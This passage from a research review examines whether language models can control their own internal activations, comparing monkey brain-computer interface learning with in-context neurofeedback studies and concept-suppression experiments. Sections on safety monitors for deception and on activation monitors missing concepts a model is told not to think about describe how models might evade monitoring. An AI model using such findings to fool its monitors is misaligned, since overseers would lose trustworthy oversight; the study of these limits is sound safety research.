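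Finally, the network had to estimate the signal from how its own activity varied with the cursor's movement. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as 50 for within-manifold mappings, but for outside-manifold mappings the estimate failed completely, and so did the retraining that relied on it.

The covariance matrix explains the failure. If we regress each neuron's activity on a single readout s = w·h, the coefficients are

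v = Cw / (wᵀCw),

whereas the correct signal is proportional to w. Multiplying by C exaggerates the directions in which activity already varies and shrinks the others. Suppose activity varies equally in every direction inside the manifold and not at all outside it. Then v points along p, the part of w inside the manifold, and the cosine between the estimated and correct signals is the length of p. This is 1 for a readout wholly inside the manifold and about 0.33 for a random readout of 90 neurons with a ten-dimensional manifold. If the readout is entirely outside, the cursor doesn't move and there is nothing to estimate.

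The variances inside a real manifold are unequal, so even a within-manifold estimate is imperfect. With variances of 9 and 4 along two directions and w = (0.6, 0.8), the estimate is proportional to (5.4, 3.2), and its cosine with w is 0.92. If the second variance is only 0.09, the cosine falls to 0.61, because the estimate has almost no component along the second direction, which matters more to the readout. In the simulations, the estimate's accuracy also increased steadily with the alignment between the decoder and the manifold, and differences in accuracy explained why some networks relearned within-manifold mappings much better than others.

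A poor error signal can therefore confine a circuit to the manifold even if the circuit can change its connections. When Feulner and Clopath adapted Golub and colleagues' analysis to their networks, reassociation best described within-manifold learning, even though all the learning had occurred in the connections among the neurons. Reassociation in monkeys is therefore consistent with re-aiming, but it doesn't prove that the connections in motor cortex stayed the same.

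The model also differs from the monkeys in its response to a bad error signal. Such a signal still changes the network's activity, but unhelpfully, whereas the monkeys could return with little disruption to the intuitive mapping after an outside-manifold session. The researchers suggest that the brain may have some way to stop learning when the error signal is invalid.

### Why small steps may help

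If a network can estimate a good error signal only when the decoder overlaps with its activity, changing the decoder in smaller steps should help. Feulner and Clopath tested this by inserting three intermediate mappings before the full outside-manifold one. In their first test, each step began with a network that had learned the previous mapping using the correct error signal. The network could then estimate a useful error signal for the next mapping, and it performed much better than with a single jump.

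The plan failed when the network had to use its own estimates at every step. Its activity didn't fully align with the first intermediate mapping, so it overlapped less with the second and gave a worse estimate there. These errors accumulated with each step, and the network performed poorly at the end.

The model therefore explains why intermediate steps could help but doesn't reproduce the monkeys' success. The schedule may explain part of the difference. The experimenters gave the monkeys five intermediate mappings and waited for good performance on each before introducing the next, which would have stopped early errors from building up. The monkeys also began with mappings that were partly inside the manifold, so they always had some control to learn from. A simulation that waited for the network to master each step could test whether the schedule is enough.

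### The benefits of staying inside the manifold

A learning system may benefit from staying inside the manifold when its error signal is noisy. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) introduces a learning rule called SPLiT that does this. One part continually estimates the main directions of variation in a recurrent network. The other learns an output from the activity along those directions alone, by repeatedly reducing the output's error. By default, the rule tracked three directions in networks of 100 or 500 neurons, so each output had three weights to learn instead of hundreds.

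When the researchers also confined the network's activity to a fixed subspace, learning was faster and required smaller changes to the output weights. When the networks traced handwritten digits, doubling the learning rate cut the error by about 65% in confined networks and 36% in unconfined ones, according to the fitted curves. Confined networks also performed better when the target they had to copy was very noisy, though this advantage shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

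Godin and Thivierge trained networks on a cursor task with eight targets, then rotated the directions that the decoder used. Rotations within the manifold did little harm to performance. Turning the decoder 45° out of the manifold caused a modest error, and turning it 90° caused a larger one.

The researchers compare this with monkeys' slow learning of outside-manifold mappings, but the resemblance is limited. In their model, the decoder adapts while the connections among the neurons stay fixed, whereas Oby and colleagues' monkeys had to change their neural activity to suit a fixed decoder. When the researchers started the rule with directions outside the manifold, the rule quickly turned those directions back towards the network's existing activity. The model therefore supports the claim that learning inside a manifold has advantages more strongly than the claim that a rule like this one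 limits motor cortex.

### New connections and old skills

Changing connections for one task can also interfere with another. In the one-layer network, the change ηwzᵀ also moves the activity for any other input z′ by η(z·z′) along w. If z and z′ have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the second readout moves 80% as far as the first. Using only the part of z at right angles to z′ avoids this, but the network then learns at 36% of the original speed. With many old tasks to protect, little of z may be left to use. If no old task depends on activity along w, however, this restriction is unnecessary.

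Some changes of this kind persist in monkeys. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, recorded neural activity as monkeys used a familiar mapping, learned a new within-manifold one and then returned to the familiar one. After the return, the activity suited the new mapping better than it had at the beginning, yet the monkeys controlled the cursor with the familiar mapping as well as before. The researchers call this a memory trace. It is possible because activity can change in most directions without affecting a given mapping's output. If the familiar readout is (1, 0) and the new one is (0.6, 0.8), moving the activity by (0, 1) leaves the familiar readout unchanged and raises the new one by 0.8.

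Simulated recurrent networks develop the same traces without any special mechanism for memory, and outside-manifold mappings leave larger ones. In one set of simulations, the researchers matched within- and outside-manifold mappings for initial error and trained the networks equally on each. The networks learned the outside-manifold mappings less well but forgot less of them after returning to the familiar mapping, so they retained more in the end.

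Interference seems to explain this. In networks trained on two mappings at once, two within-manifold mappings were harder to combine than one within-manifold and one outside-manifold mapping. When two mappings read the same few patterns, practice with the familiar one tends to undo what the network learned for the other. Changing activity along a direction that the familiar mapping doesn't read causes no error in that mapping, so further practice with it is less likely to reverse what the network learned.

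A memory trace does not reliably show where learning took place, because the traces also appeared when only a separate, upstream network could learn. They shrank when the network received a strong cue about which mapping was in use, even though it retained the new mapping almost perfectly. Low interference in these simulations also doesn't guarantee that a language model can do without its low-variance directions, since GPT-2 turned out to need them.

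Whether a network can learn to move along a direction outside the manifold therefore depends on what is allowed to change, what error signal guides the change, and how long the network practises, and any claim that it can't should state these conditions. Monkeys made little progress with outside-manifold mappings in a few hundred trials but learned them over one or two weeks of stepwise practice. Simulated networks with a correct error signal learned them as easily as other mappings. Fine-tuning a language model is closer to the simulated case, because gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the training objective.

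## What language models do when shown scores of their own activations

A language model can't use gradient descent while answering a prompt, because its weights stay fixed. It can learn to move a readout of its own activations only from the scores in its prompt, much as a monkey learns from the cursor within one session. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues reported that models can do this and that some directions are far easier to move along than others. In September 2026, a second group objected that the models might only be continuing a pattern in the text. A third group tested this objection a month later by having one model write sentences while the scores came from another model's activations.

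### Learning from labelled sentences

Ji-An and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They took 1,200 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and used half to find directions and half for the tests. One direction came from a linear probe for morality, and the others were principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the model's activations. The researchers found these directions separately at five depths, from the first layer to the last.

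Each prompt contained up to 256 sentences, each labelled 1 or 0 depending on which side of the median its activation along one direction fell. The instructions described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain" but did not specify the direction.

Each prompt set one of three tasks. In the reporting task, the model predicted the label of a new sentence. In the free-writing task, it wrote a sentence imitating the examples with a given label. The given-sentence task kept the free-writing instruction but used a random sentence from the dataset as the model's reply.

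They measured control with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the spread:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s.

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average projections when the instruction asks for label 1 and label 0, and s is the standard deviation within each condition, pooled across the two. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.6 and s is 0.5, then d is 1.2. If both distributions are bell-shaped with equal spread, a random score from the label-1 condition is higher than one from the label-0 condition 76% of the time when d is 1, 64% when d is 0.5, and 50% when d is 0. Dividing by s puts directions with very different variances on the same scale, so a late component doesn't get a low d merely because activity varies little along it.

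A model might also react to the digits 0 and 1 themselves, so the researchers swapped the labels in half of the runs to cancel any such effect.

### Ordering by meaning and by variance

In the reporting task, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose fastest for the morality direction. The models reported early components more accurately than late ones. No direction has more variance than the first component, so variance can't explain why accuracy rose fastest for the morality direction. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this to the direction's clear meaning. A classifier with full access to the activations predicted the labels much better than the models did, so the models were using only part of the information in their activations.

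*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reporting test with competing answers to a question, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France. The researchers measured how easily they could decode each answer from a model's activations while it reasoned. After seeing examples, models often predicted this measure well above chance, and their predictions changed when the researchers amplified one of the answers inside the model. This effect is better evidence than accuracy alone that the reports depend on the activations, but it doesn't show that a model can change them.

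The directions ranked in much the same order in the free-writing task as in the reporting task. Control was strongest along the morality direction and stronger along early components than late ones, with some exceptions among the first few. The given-sentence task showed a similar pattern, but the effects were much smaller and close to zero in the early layers. Control along the morality direction generally increased with depth and model size. Llama-3.1-70B, when writing freely, sometimes pushed its activations beyond the values they had without the control instruction.

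Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether a prompt moved its target direction more than other directions. They defined control precision as the size of the effect on the target divided by the average size of the effect on all the components they measured. In both control tasks, average precision was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. From this they estimate that the controllable space in Llama-3.1-8B has between 32 and 128 dimensions, or 1–3% of the 4,096 available.

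This estimate assumes that no component is inherently easier to shift than another, and the same experiment casts doubt on that. Suppose every prompt, whatever its target, shifts component 1 by 0.8 standard deviations and component 512 by 0.2. The average shift is 0.5, so prompts aimed at component 1 have a precision of 1.6 and prompts aimed at component 512 have a precision of 0.4, although no prompt affects its target in particular. Something like this may have happened, since prompts that targeted an early component usually moved it less than prompts with other targets did. Early components may respond to almost any change in the prompt.

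The late components are also poorly defined. The researchers computed them from 600 sentences, which can determine at most 599 components. The 512th is therefore close to the last, and it would probably point in a different direction if they had drawn a different 600 sentences.

### The comparison with the intrinsic manifold

In the published abstract, Ji-An and colleagues call the directions a model can report or control its "metacognitive space". They consider its small size consistent with the experiments in which monkeys learned mappings inside the intrinsic manifold more easily than those outside it.

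The resemblance is weaker than it looks, at least for free writing. Because the researchers split the labels at the median, about half of the ordinary sentences in the dataset have each label, even for component 512, so a model could get either label by writing a suitable ordinary sentence. When it failed, it probably hadn't learned which sentences were suitable. An outside-manifold mapping, by contrast, rewards combinations of activity that the monkey's motor cortex rarely produces. In re-aiming terms, the free-writing task mainly tests whether the model can find the right command among those it already has.

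Animals can learn to control single neurons, even though these often have no obvious meaning and may carry little of the shared variance. Ji-An and colleagues attribute this to the synaptic changes that longer practice allows, and suggest testing the idea with drugs that block such changes. If they are right, an animal given these drugs should have the same limits as a model that can only learn in context. But Fetz and Baker's monkeys learned to drive single neurons within minutes. A simpler explanation is that raising a neuron's firing rate seldom requires unfamiliar activity.

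### The objection that the text reveals the target

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could pass Ji-An and colleagues' tests without any access to its activations. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating, a reader can tell what kind of sentence should come next. A model that continues the pattern will score well on a morality probe, because kind sentences produce the activations the probe detects.

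A stricter proposed standard is privileged access. A model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode that quantity and an observer who sees only the text can't reliably work it out. The idea comes from Song and colleagues, who studied whether models know their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. One model had seemed to report its temperature correctly. Song and colleagues found that such reports followed the style of the text, so a request for a "crazy" sentence led the model to report a high temperature whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could also guess the temperature.

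Aoki and colleagues extend the objection to the given-sentence task. By the time the researchers insert their own sentence, the model may have prepared a different one to fit the requested label. Traces of that plan could raise the morality score on the inserted words.

The readout would still have moved under that explanation, and the words can't account for the movement because the researchers chose them at random. The movement matters to anyone who relies on a probe, whatever caused it. Using an existing skill doesn't disqualify a model, since monkeys also control a cursor by reusing familiar activity. But a monkey has to discover what to do from the cursor, while the model may infer it from the examples. Knowing what to do might be all the model needs, since most of the 25 models in *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* could strengthen a named concept on command. The objection is therefore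 strong against the claim that models discover a hidden direction from their own activity, but weaker against the claim that they can shift their activity along one.

### The same sentence for fifty turns

Aoki and colleagues removed the examples. They told a model to maximise a score while replying with the same sentence every time, and showed it a score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The prompt didn't explain the score. Each session lasted 50 turns. They tested the 8 and 70 billion weight versions of Llama-3.1 and the 8 and 32 billion weight versions of Qwen3.

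The scores came from probes for sentiment, morality and truth, which the researchers trained on three datasets and at five depths. In some sessions the score was the probe's estimated probability that a sentence was positive, acceptable or true, times 100. In others it was 100 minus that number, so the model had to shift the probe's output the opposite way. In a third set, the scores were random. Each dataset supplied about 250 sentences for the model to repeat.

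The experiment has to compare opposite rewards because the sentiment probe's output at the middle layer rose over the turns under all three scoring rules, including the random one. A researcher who ran only the sessions rewarding positive sentiment could easily have mistaken this drift for the model controlling its activations.

The researchers compared the two opposite rewards at the final turn in 120 settings. Half the comparisons used the probe's output, and the other half used the model's own answer when asked, outside the feedback loop, whether the sentence was positive, acceptable or true. After correction for multiple tests, 45 comparisons differed significantly in the rewarded direction. Of the 60 that used the probe, 24 did. The table shows at how many of the five depths this happened.

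| Model | Sentiment | Morality | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Chance alone wouldn't produce 24 such results. But in at least 11 of the 60 comparisons, the probe's output moved the wrong way, ending higher when low outputs were rewarded than when high outputs were, by a gap that chance would produce at most once in 200 tries. Six of these were in Qwen3-32B, where the output moved significantly in the rewarded direction only four times. Feedback clearly affected the activations, but it didn't reliably move them in the instructed direction.

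The effects were also small, with every d below 0.5. A tiny effect can be significant here because the researchers compared each sentence with itself. Suppose the probe's output varies across sentences with a standard deviation of 0.3, and switching the reward changes the output by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in that change. Then d is 0.1, but with 256 sentences the average change is almost five standard errors from zero.

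The displayed scores may have caused the sentiment results without any attempt by the model to steer. The probe's output drifted upwards, so the scores tended to rise when high outputs earned high scores and to fall when low outputs earned them. Seeing good scores may make a model's activations look more positive, and seeing bad scores may make them look more negative, which would produce a difference in the rewarded direction. This could help explain why sentiment gave half of the significant probe results.

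Hiding the scoring rule doesn't seem to explain the weak effects. Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that said the score came from a probe on the model's activations. The number of significant results fell from 45 to 38, and no effect on the probe's output exceeded d = 0.25.

A more basic obstacle is that the scores contain little information about the target direction. If the readout is s = w·h, where w is the target direction and h is the model's activation vector, each turn supplies one equation about w. After 50 turns, the differences between the activation vectors span at most 49 dimensions, and the scores contain no information about the rest of w. For a random unit-length w in Llama-3.1-8B, the part inside those 49 dimensions typically has a length of √(49/4096), or about 0.11, so even perfect inference would yield a direction with a cosine of only about 0.11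 to w. Real probes should do better than random directions because they tend to align with directions in which activations vary. However, the repeated sentence keeps that variation small, and the model generates its replies without the random noise that gives an animal new information on every trial.

Failing Aoki and colleagues' test doesn't prove that a model lacks privileged control, although passing it would have shown such control. Aoki and colleagues conclude only that text patterns remain a possible explanation for Ji-An and colleagues' results.

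### A second model as the writer

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish three reasons a readout could move as instructed. The writer could learn from the scores which sentences work, the model could choose sentences using access to its own activations, or the model could process a given sentence differently. Only a model that writes for itself could benefit from such access when choosing sentences, so they also had other models write the sentences and compared the results.

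They built 42 readouts, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truth. Twelve used directions drawn from different ranges of principal components. Twelve more used directions in the part of the activations that a separate language model couldn't reconstruct from the words. For these 30, the readout was the average over the sentence's tokens of

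cos(h − μ, w),

where μ is the average activation at that layer. Using the cosine removes the effect of the vector's overall length. The last twelve readouts had no fixed direction and measured how sharply the activations turn, or how abruptly they change, from one token to the next.

The researchers rescaled each readout so that its median on a reference set of sentences was 50 and its 1st and 99th percentiles were 100 points apart. If the readout's distribution is roughly bell-shaped, one standard deviation across sentences is about 21 points.

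The free-writing experiment used five models, and each wrote for itself and for the other four. In each of a session's 20 turns, the writer produced a sentence of 10 to 20 words, and the researchers fed it to the subject model with the same conversation as context, then showed the writer the resulting score. They paired every session with one that displayed random scores and measured movement as the difference between the two. In all, they ran 168,000 sessions.

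By the last turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own readouts an average of 24 points in the instructed direction, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The average changes for GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and OLMo-3.1-32B were within one point of zero. But Gemma and Qwen moved the other models' readouts about as much as their own.

The researchers estimated how far each model should move its own readouts if writing for itself gave it no advantage. They fitted the results from the 20 pairs of different models with a sum of three terms: an overall average, the writer's competence and the subject's susceptibility. For example, if the average movement is 6 points, and a model's competence as a writer adds 5 and its susceptibility as a subject adds 2, it should move its own readouts by 13 points. If it moves them by 15, the excess is 2. None of the five models had an excess significantly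 above zero. A sum may be the wrong formula, because an incompetent writer presumably moves nothing, however susceptible the subject. But if the two factors multiply, the sum would tend to underestimate how far a good writer can move a susceptible subject's readouts, which would create a false excess rather than hide a real one.

The results also limit how much the subjects could have moved their readouts through internal processing. If Gemma or Qwen had been shifting its activations while reading, its readouts should have moved even when Mistral or OLMo wrote the sentences, but they didn't.

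The models could therefore learn from the scores which sentences worked, even for readouts without an obvious meaning. The successful models reused sentences more often than the others. Qwen repeated its previous sentence word for word in 28.5% of valid turns and Gemma in 21.6%, compared with 1.8% for Mistral and none for OLMo. Keeping a sentence that scores well and occasionally trying another is a simple way to search, though GPT-OSS also repeated itself in 14.9% of turns without success. Topic alone was evidently a poor guide to the score. In a session where Qwen had to raise a component readout, a sentence about the secrets of an ancient library scored 78, but its next attempt, about a mysterious artifact that whispered ancient secrets, scored 21.

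### Fixed text and the objective difference

Baldelli and colleagues ran a fixed-text test to find out whether a model can process a given sentence differently on demand, which tests with outside writers can't settle. They used ten models, 40 sentences and the same 42 readouts. At each of 30 turns, they inserted the sentence as the model's reply, so the model generated nothing. They ran each session with and without a description of the readout in the prompt.

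Their measure is the objective difference. Let τ_max be the average score in real sessions minus the average score in random-score sessions when the instruction is to raise the score, and let τ_min be the same quantity when the instruction is to lower it. Then

objective difference = τ_max − τ_min.

Suppose real feedback raises the readout by 3 points whether the model is told to raise it or lower it. Each effect alone might look meaningful, but the objective difference is correctly zero because the instruction did not change the effect. If real feedback instead raises the readout by 3 points when the model is told to raise it and by 1 point when told to lower it, the objective difference is 3 − 1 = 2.

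Three models moved their readouts as instructed. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest objective difference, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The difference was within 0.2 points of zero for the other seven models. The effects in the two Qwen models appeared within the first few turns and persisted, whether or not the prompt described the readout. Gemma's effect appeared only in the last turns, and at the end it was visible only when the prompt described the readout.

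These movements are very small. If the values are normally distributed, 1.8 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. The objective difference also sums the movement in both directions, so it corresponds to 0.9 points for each instruction. By writing freely, Qwen3.5-27B had moved its readouts about 12 times as far, and Gemma, the best writer, had moved its own more than 100 times as far. A model's skill at finding the right words is therefore weak evidence of how well it can change its processing.

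The speed of the Qwen effect suggests how it arises. After five turns, a model has seen only five scores, far too few to identify a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. At most, it could have learned whether the way its activations had been changing raised or lowered the score, and then strengthened or reversed that change. This explanation is speculative, and Baldelli and colleagues leave the mechanism to future experiments that intervene on the activations.

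The objective difference doesn't rule out every other explanation. Random scores may affect a model differently when it is told to raise the score than when it is told to lower it, and the researchers acknowledge they can't exclude this. The subtraction also wouldn't remove the effect of good and bad scores on a model's apparent mood, because a rising score means success under one instruction and failure under the other. Averaging over 42 readouts helps, since such an effect should move some readouts in the instructed direction and others in the opposite direction.

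### Directions from different bands of components

The twelve component readouts provide the closest existing test of a manifold limit in language models. Baldelli and colleagues computed principal components from 20,000 sentences, which supports much later components than 600 sentences can. At each of two depths, they drew 100 random directions from each of three bands of components (ranks 20 to 200, 200 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 3,000). From each set of 100, they kept the two directions whose scores were hardest to predict from sentence length, word length and the probability of the text. If low variance limits control, the objective difference should shrink from the first band to the last.

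The appendix plots the objective difference of every readout for four models, but the paper reports no average for each band and no test of whether the bands differ. It does report that in the two Qwen models, readouts a third of the way through the network barely moved, and most of the effect came from readouts two thirds of the way through. There are 19 readouts at each of these depths and four that compare depths. If only the 19 deeper ones moved, their average in Qwen3.5-27B would be about 4 points, compared with 1.8 across all 42 readouts.

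The experiment could detect only a strong effect of variance. Each band has two directions at the depth where readouts moved, so a single unusual direction could create or hide a trend. The bands also leave out the first 19 components. In models where a few dozen components account for much of the variance, even the first band would lie mostly beyond the directions that dominate activity. Comparing the bands would then be like comparing three kinds of outside-manifold mapping, with no within-manifold mapping included.

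The 100-point scale measures each readout relative to its usual variation, so equal results across the bands would still mean that low-variance directions move less in absolute terms. Suppose readout A has a standard deviation of 1 and readout B has one of 0.1, both in the original units. If a model can push its activations 0.05 units along either direction, A moves by about 1 point and B by about 11. If it can push them only in proportion to their usual variation, both move by the same number of points. Cohen's d is also relative to variation, so the decline that Ji-An and colleagues found for late components is steeper than the decline in variance alone would produce.

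### Scores from safety monitors

Baldelli and colleagues repeated the fixed-text test with eight models and monitors trained to detect deception and five other properties. On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score as instructed when it replied without reasoning first. Only Qwen3.5-27B had a positive objective difference, about one point, which came from raising the score. Letting the models reason before each reply made the results noisier and gave them no lasting control on average.

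The monitors' scores for the repeated sentence still drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. Something in the growing conversation moved the activations far along the directions in which the models had failed to steer them.

### What survives of the original ordering

For free writing, the order that Ji-An and colleagues found is probably real, but it reflects how easy each direction is to infer from labelled examples rather than access to activations. A direction is easier to infer if it has a clear meaning or accounts for a lot of the variation between sentences. That explains why the same order appeared in the reporting task. The order also doesn't mark a fixed limit, because Gemma and Qwen moved readouts that the researchers had chosen for their obscurity. These two models had advantages that the earlier ones lacked, including numerical scores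 instead of two labels and 19 attempts instead of one.

There is little evidence that meaning helps when the text is fixed. All three of Aoki and colleagues' probes had clear meanings, but the models controlled none of them reliably. The evidence on variance comes almost entirely from Ji-An and colleagues' given-sentence task, where the examples may have revealed the target. Nobody has yet shown that the order holds when the text doesn't reveal the target.

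The effect of depth has replicated somewhat better. Two of the three studies found more control in deeper layers, but in Aoki and colleagues' data, the 24 significant probe results are spread almost evenly over the five depths. The evidence on size is also mixed. In Aoki and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B produced 19 significant results and Qwen3-32B only 6, while the two Llama models produced 10 each. In Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-text test, the larger models in the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families showed an effect and the smaller ones didn't, but Qwen3-32B showed none.

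The ordering is therefore only weak evidence that an intrinsic manifold confines what a language model can do with its activations. The drift in the monitors' scores suggests that the models' activations can move far enough along at least those directions. The models lacked a way to learn from a few dozen scores how to move them the right way. This is closer to the re-aiming theory's account, in which a monkey has a suitable command but hasn't discovered that it helps. Whether low-variance directions are also hard to reach when the text is held fixed remains an open question.

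## Why models raise a concept more readily than they suppress it

In the geometry described so far, reversing a change in activity reverses its effect on a readout, and a linear network needs the same amount of input either way. Language models don't seem to have this symmetry. Telling a model to think about a named concept usually strengthens the concept greatly in its activations, while telling it not to leaves the concept near, or somewhat above, its level when nobody mentions it. Variance and linear controllability are the same for both signs of a direction, so they can't explain this difference, and the sign may be a separate limit. The size of this limit depends heavily on what researchers compare the suppressed concept with.

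### Thinking about one thing while writing another

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models to copy a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the contrasting condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The copied sentence is the same in both conditions, as in the fixed-text test.

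To measure how strongly a model represented a word, Lindsey made a vector for that word. For "aquariums", he recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", just before the model would answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words to remove whatever all such prompts have in common. He then computed the cosine between this vector and the activation at every token of the copied sentence, at layers throughout the model. The baseline was the cosine with the vectors of unrelated words.

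In all nine models, the instruction to think about a word raised the word's cosine above the baseline and above its level when the prompt said not to think about it. In most of the models, the cosine stayed above the baseline even under the second instruction. The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end, and it tended to be larger in older and less capable models. By the final layer, the cosine had fallen to the baseline in Claude Opus 4.1 but not in the Claude 3 models, which Lindsey takes as a sign that the older models were closer to saying the word.

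In Opus 4.1, promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as asking directly. Sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no gap. This suggests that the prompt has to give the model a reason to think about the word or not, and that positive or negative wording near it is not enough.

### The white bear study

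People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more than people given no such instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They took writing prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment" and added a request to include a white bear, a ban on mentioning one, a ban on something unrelated, or nothing. A fifth version banned the concept without naming it, telling the model not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". They tested 17 concepts with 136 writing prompts. For each concept and layer, a linear probe gave a score between 0 and 1.

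Even when the ban only described the concept, the concept's score at layer 32 was 0.529 higher than when the prompt left it out (d = 1.74). The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, with peak differences of 0.526 and 0.481. In this comparison between models, Llama's difference peaked at layer 1, so layer 32 may not be special.

The models did not show the strong form of the human effect, in which a ban makes a concept more prominent than a request to include it. Averaged over Llama's layers, the score was 0.772 with a request to include the concept, 0.553 with the indirect ban and 0.138 with neither.

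These scores probably reflect the instruction itself more than what the model did afterwards. The researchers averaged activations over all the tokens, apparently including those of the prompt. When they used only the tokens associated with the concept, the direct ban and the request to include the concept both scored exactly 0.802 at layer 0, where the activations hold little more than the identity of each word. We would expect this if the probe was applied to the same words in both prompts. The scores were still close at layer 32, at 0.846 and 0.870. The study therefore shows that a model represents a concept mentioned in its prompt, even in a ban, but not that the concept persists while the model writes about something else.

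The researchers also found that when the model was told to avoid a concept, its text was slightly closer in meaning to that concept than text from the plain writing prompt, by 0.012 on their similarity scale. But text written under a ban on something unrelated was closer still, although some of it named the concept. The 0.012 difference is therefore poor evidence that the banned concept leaked into the writing.

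### A comparison with no instruction

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated Lindsey's copying task with 25 open models of 4 to 744 billion weights, 50 neutral sentences and ten concrete concepts, such as bread. They added a condition in which the model copied the sentence with no instruction about any concept. Their readout was the projection on the concept's direction, which equals the cosine multiplied by the length of the activation vector, averaged over the copied tokens. They expressed each effect as

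d′ = (m₁ − m₀) / s₀,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections with and without the instruction, and s₀ is the standard deviation across sentences without it. They averaged d′ over the concepts and used the layer with the largest effect. The table shows some of the results, with the sign reversed for suppression so that a positive fall means the concept dropped below its unmentioned level.

| Model | Rise when asked to think of the concept | Fall when asked not to |
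|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6V 106B | 16.06 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Across all 25 models, the median rise was 8.14 and the median fall was 0.21. In six models the fall was negative, so the concept stayed above its unmentioned level even at the best layer. The small positive values are weak evidence of suppression, because picking the best of many layers tends to produce a positive number by chance. Most models therefore only brought the concept back to roughly its unmentioned level. A rise of 14 is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the unit is the variation in "bread" across sentences unrelated to bread, which is probably small.

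Most models could also control how much they raised a concept. When prompted for a thought at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B put the four levels in the right order almost every time. Gemma 3 27B could keep a concept raised while factoring polynomials without losing accuracy, although the effect was uncertain on the hardest problems.

Larger models were not reliably better at controlling their activations. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, the researchers' forum post, reports that the newest model had the lowest overall control score in five of the seven model families. In two Olmo models with public training checkpoints, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.38 before any assistant training, although nobody had trained them to control their activations. Monitors that read activations generally detected a concept when the model was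 told to think about it, but usually missed it when the model was told not to.

### Whether the studies conflict

The white bear study reports strong traces of a suppressed concept, while Kowalski and colleagues report almost none. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the main reason. They gave different instructions and measured in different places.

| Study | Negative instruction | Tokens read | Baseline | Suppressed concept |
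|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Don't think about it | Copied sentence | Other words' vectors | Above baseline in most models |
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Don't mention it | All tokens, apparently with the prompt | Prompt without the concept | Far above baseline |
| Kowalski and colleagues | Don't think about it | Copied sentence | Same vector, no instruction | Near baseline |

The two results are compatible. A model can represent bread while it reads "do not think about bread" and retain little trace of it by the time it copies a sentence about a bus. An instruction not to mention something also doesn't require the model to stop representing it, and a model may need to represent white bears to leave them out of a description of the Arctic.

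The disagreement with Lindsey is smaller and comes specifically from whether researchers measure cosines or projections. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, Kowalski and colleagues found that when the model was told not to think about a concept, the cosine stayed above its level when the concept wasn't mentioned. But the activation vector also became shorter, which brought the projection back to near its baseline. Suppose the vector normally has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.02 with the concept, giving a projection of 2. If the cosine rises to 0.025 and the length falls to 80, the projection is still 2. A researcher would then find a trace of the concept by measuring cosines but not by measuring projections.

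The cosine may better indicate what the model can use. A typical transformer layer rescales the vector to a standard size before processing it, so later layers respond mainly to its direction. Shortening the vector also shrinks its projection on every direction, so it doesn't suppress one concept in particular. Judged by the cosine, Gemma 3 27B had not fully suppressed the concept.

Averaging over the sentence can also hide traces of a suppressed concept. A trace of size 6 on one token of a 12-token sentence adds only 0.5 to the average. When traces remained, they were strongest on punctuation and on words such as "the", perhaps because the copying task places fewer demands on the activations there.

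A reader of the forum post suggested that a model may have to keep a representation of "avoid bread" to follow the instruction, and that this could lie in a different direction from the ordinary representation of bread. The projection would then return to its baseline even though the model still held the information. Kowalski and colleagues accepted that this was possible.

### A small set of thoughts the model can put into words

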